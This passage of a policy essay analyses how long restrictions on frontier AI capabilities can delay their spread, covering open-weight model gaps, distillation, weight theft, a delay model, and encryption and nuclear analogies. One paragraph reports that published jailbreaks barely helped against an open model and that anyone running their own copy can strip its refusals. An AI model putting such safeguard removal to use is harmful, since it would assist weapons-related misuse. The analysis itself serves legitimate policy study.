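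| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with private questions | 8 to 10 months |

The difference between the last two rows probably means that some open models look better than they are, because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. CAISI's results fit this explanation. GLM-5.2 scored 91 percent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 93 on a well-known public science test, but they scored 42 and 80 on a private programming test. The science test may also have become too easy to show differences between good models.

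None of these estimates measures how much a model would help with a biological or chemical weapon, and AISI warns against applying its result to other abilities. The gap could be smaller for textbook science, where GLM-5.2 already does well, and larger for long projects in which a model has to plan, notice mistakes and recover. The gap in weapons-related abilities is the most important missing number for weapons policy, and government institutes that already test open models could measure it.

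AI capabilities also get cheaper as they spread. AISI compared costs on hacking tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost 28 cents, about a forty-fifth as much. The saving from Claude Opus 4.6 to GLM-5.2 was smaller, from $15.17 to $6.12. These figures slightly overstate how well the open models compare, because V4-Pro did much worse on long simulated attacks. In 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. People can run such models without a data centre or an account that someone could close.

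The leading open models have safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models it had tested, but much more often, and in more detail, than American ones. Published jailbreaks did not help much and often made the answers less detailed. The test did not check whether the answers were correct, so it doesn't show how useful they would be. Z.ai published no safeguard results of its own.

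These results are for the model as Z.ai released it. CAISI treats them as a lower bound on how easy the model is to misuse, because anyone running their own copy can remove its tendency to refuse. Filtering the training data therefore matters more for open models than for closed ones.

### Distillation

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, also makes chip controls and secure weights less effective. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The developer doesn't need the stronger model's weights, and it needs less computing power than it would to develop the same abilities from scratch.

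In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. Distillation is not illegal in itself, and companies routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own large models. But OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation in talks as a standard technique.

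One American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. It is impossible to tell from the published gaps which account is right, because skilled engineers, rented chips and distillation would all narrow them. Both accounts also suit interested parties, since the first helps officials who want stricter controls and the second helps Chinese companies that want credit for their work.

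The weapons risk from distillation depends on which abilities it passes on. If classifiers block dangerous answers about biology, few of those answers will reach the new model's training data. The new model could still learn to reason better about science in general, and it would not come with the original company's classifiers. Managed access helps because a developer cannot easily distil a model that only vetted institutions can use. Limits on ordinary accounts help less, since a company can open many accounts and spread its questions among them.

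### How much delay a restriction buys

The delay from restricting a capability can be no longer than the fastest way around the restriction. For a frontier model there are four main ways. A developer may publish an open-weight model that is as good, a thief may copy the weights, someone may distil the model, or a rival may offer the same ability with weaker safeguards. So:

delay = the shortest of (open release, theft, distillation, rival developer)

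The table shows this calculation in months. The figures for open release come from the measured gaps. The others are assumptions, because nobody has published good estimates of them.

| Case | Open release | Theft | Distillation | Rival | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical current gap | 6 | 24 | 9 | 12 | 6 |
| Short gap | 4 | 24 | 9 | 12 | 4 |
| Long gap | 10 | 24 | 9 | 12 | 9 |
| Open developers leave the ability out | Never | 24 | 9 | 12 | 9 |
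| They leave it out, and companies stop distillation | Never | 24 | Never | 12 | 12 |
| A thief succeeds in the second month | 6 | 2 | 9 | 12 | 2 |

Blocking the shortest route to a dangerous ability delays access only until the next shortest route is complete. Persuading every open developer to leave out the ability would be a great diplomatic achievement, but on these assumptions it would add three months of delay. Spending heavily to stop distillation would add no delay while open release takes six months.

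When estimating how long a restriction will delay access to a model, it is better to give theft of the weights a monthly probability than to assume a date for it. Suppose thieves have a 2 percent chance of success each month. If open release would end the restriction after 6 months, the risk of theft cuts the expected delay only to about 5.7 months. If the fastest route other than theft would take 24 months, the same risk cuts the expected delay to about 19 months. Guarding the weights therefore becomes more valuable as the other routes become slower.

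A delay is useful mainly when defenders use it to prepare. If a defence takes ten months to prepare and the restriction lasts six, people are exposed for four months instead of ten.

| Time needed to prepare the defence | Exposed after a 4-month delay | Exposed after a 6-month delay | Exposed after a 10-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 months | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 24 months | 20 | 18 | 14 |

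Microsoft and its partners spent about ten months repairing DNA-screening software, and the new American screening policy needs eleven months to take full effect. Most of the measured gaps between restricted and open models are shorter than that. A six-month restriction is therefore much more useful if defenders get the model on the first day and already have money and staff. If they start planning only when the open version appears, the delay achieves very little.

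The calculation leaves out several things. The routes affect each other, since distillation speeds up open release and a thief might publish a stolen model. The delay begins when the capability exists, so a company that tests a model privately for three months gives defenders extra time if it lets them use the model during testing. The calculation also applies only to people who depend on somebody else's model, not to a government that can train its own.

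### Centrifuges and encryption software

Nuclear supplier controls show how long export controls can delay the spread of a technology that is slow to copy. In the mid-1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole centrifuge designs from a Dutch company where he had worked. Even with these designs, Pakistan needed about a decade to enrich enough uranium for a bomb. It had to buy special metals and precision parts abroad, evade a growing set of export controls, and learn to keep thousands of machines spinning. Khan's network later sold designs and equipment to Libya, which still had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its programme in 2003.

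Encryption software is the opposite case. Until the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition. Companies could generally export encryption only with 40-bit keys, which allow about 1.1 trillion combinations. In 1995 a French student broke one such key in eight days using idle computers. PGP, a free American program without this limit, had already spread around the world soon after its release in 1991. Its supporters later printed the source code as a book, which they could legally export, and volunteers abroad scanned it back into computers.

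By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. American companies complained that export controls cost them sales to foreign competitors without keeping encryption from criminals or spies. Banks, shops and dissidents needed the same software that worried the police, so the government could not restrict one use without restricting the others. It dropped most of the controls in January 2000.

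The controls delayed strong encryption for ordinary people outside North America, who for several years used browsers with weak encryption because that was what American companies shipped. A determined user could still get strong encryption almost at once. The controls also did lasting harm, because programmers never removed the old weak keys. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using them.

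Access to AI seems likely to follow the same pattern. Refusals in a popular chatbot affect the many people who use whatever is easiest, but the few who go looking can download a model instead. Refusals still give some protection against weapons, because some would-be attackers are impulsive or lack skill, though they are a poor defence against a patient group with one good programmer.

These cases suggest four conditions for a restriction that lasts. There must be few suppliers, because each additional one could become the quickest way to get the capability. If each supplier independently has a 10 percent chance of releasing a capability in a given year, the chance that none does is 73 percent with three suppliers, 35 percent with ten and 4 percent with thirty. The dangerous use must also be separable from the useful ones, or the burden on honest users will eventually end the restriction,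 as happened with encryption. Someone must be able to detect transfers. Finally, copying must be slow, so that one leak doesn't quickly give everyone the capability.

| Technology | Few suppliers | Separable uses | Visible transfers | Slow copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment equipment | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Yes |
| Encryption software in the 1990s | No | No | No | No |
| Advanced AI chips | Yes | No | Partly, as renting and smuggling hide some | Yes |
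| Closed frontier models | Yes, for now | Partly, through classifiers and managed access | Partly, as the company sees normal use but may miss a theft | No, once the weights leak |
| Published open-weight models | No | No | No | No |
| New data on dangerous pathogens | Yes | Mostly | Partly | No, once someone publishes it |

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a working paper on coordination failures, is gloomier. It argues that AI lacks every condition that helped nuclear, biological and chemical arms control succeed, and its list of problems includes inseparable uses, low barriers to entry and the lack of substitutes. That is close to the table's row for open models, but Dasdan asks whether countries can restrain AI development in general. Chips and pathogen data are easier to control because only a few suppliers make them, and a government can restrict either one without agreement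 on the rest of AI.

### The argument over open release

The best-known proposal to restrict the spread of AI itself is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They want governments to treat advanced chips somewhat like fissile material, tracking where each one is and licensing its resale. They also want the weights of the most capable models guarded as closely as weapons secrets, and they expect companies to build in safeguards against terrorist use. They argue that even rivals such as the United States and China share an interest in keeping these capabilities from terrorists, as they did with nuclear material.

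That shared interest is real, and the proposal for chips meets most of the four conditions. The proposal for weights depends on developers not publishing equally capable models. A terrorist does not need to break into an American data centre if a Chinese company, or an American one encouraged by the White House, releases a similar model for free six months later.

Pan and Cheng take the opposing view, that nuclear-style safeguards fail against models people run locally. A nuclear inspector can notice missing uranium, but copying a model leaves the original in place. The copy may run offline in an ordinary-looking office. Even inspectors with unlimited access rights would not know which of millions of computers to examine.

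This objection holds for models that are already public. It is weaker against controls that apply before publication, when a model is still in a few large data centres and its developer can decide what to leave out. It also has little bearing on controls on the materials a weapon needs, such as screening DNA orders.

Defenders of open release point out that a hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to another company, and that a poor country can adapt one to its languages and diseases without asking permission. Researchers can study the weights to find out how models go wrong. AISI acknowledges these advantages and uses open models in some of its safety research. Scientists in developing countries can also use open models without being vetted by foreign companies.

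In 2024 the NTIA, an agency that advises the American president on telecommunications, found too little evidence to justify restricting open-weight models and recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act. That was reasonable for the models of the time, but it is harder to defend now that leading companies restrict some of their own models as a precaution and open models with similar capabilities follow within months.

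Clem Delangue, who heads the model-sharing site Hugging Face, argues that open models help defenders more than attackers. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, and he says a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, calls this overstated because a hospital cannot change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

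Delangue's argument works better for software than for disease. A programmer who finds a flaw can send the repair to millions of computers overnight. Someone who uses an open model to design a vaccine still has to test, manufacture and distribute it, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. Defenders can also get most of the benefit of open models through managed access, though that leaves out the small laboratories that open release helps most.

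Much of the disagreement would disappear if developers published their models without the narrow set of abilities useful for weapons. A hospital, a translator or a small software company would hardly notice that an open model knew little about enhancing viruses. Filtering the training data costs little, and a developer could have outsiders try to restore the missing knowledge while it can still decide not to release the model. The filter would mainly delay people who lack the data and skills to undo it. Chinese companies would have to take part for this to work, and the new AI dialogue between Washington and Beijing is an obvious place to ask them.
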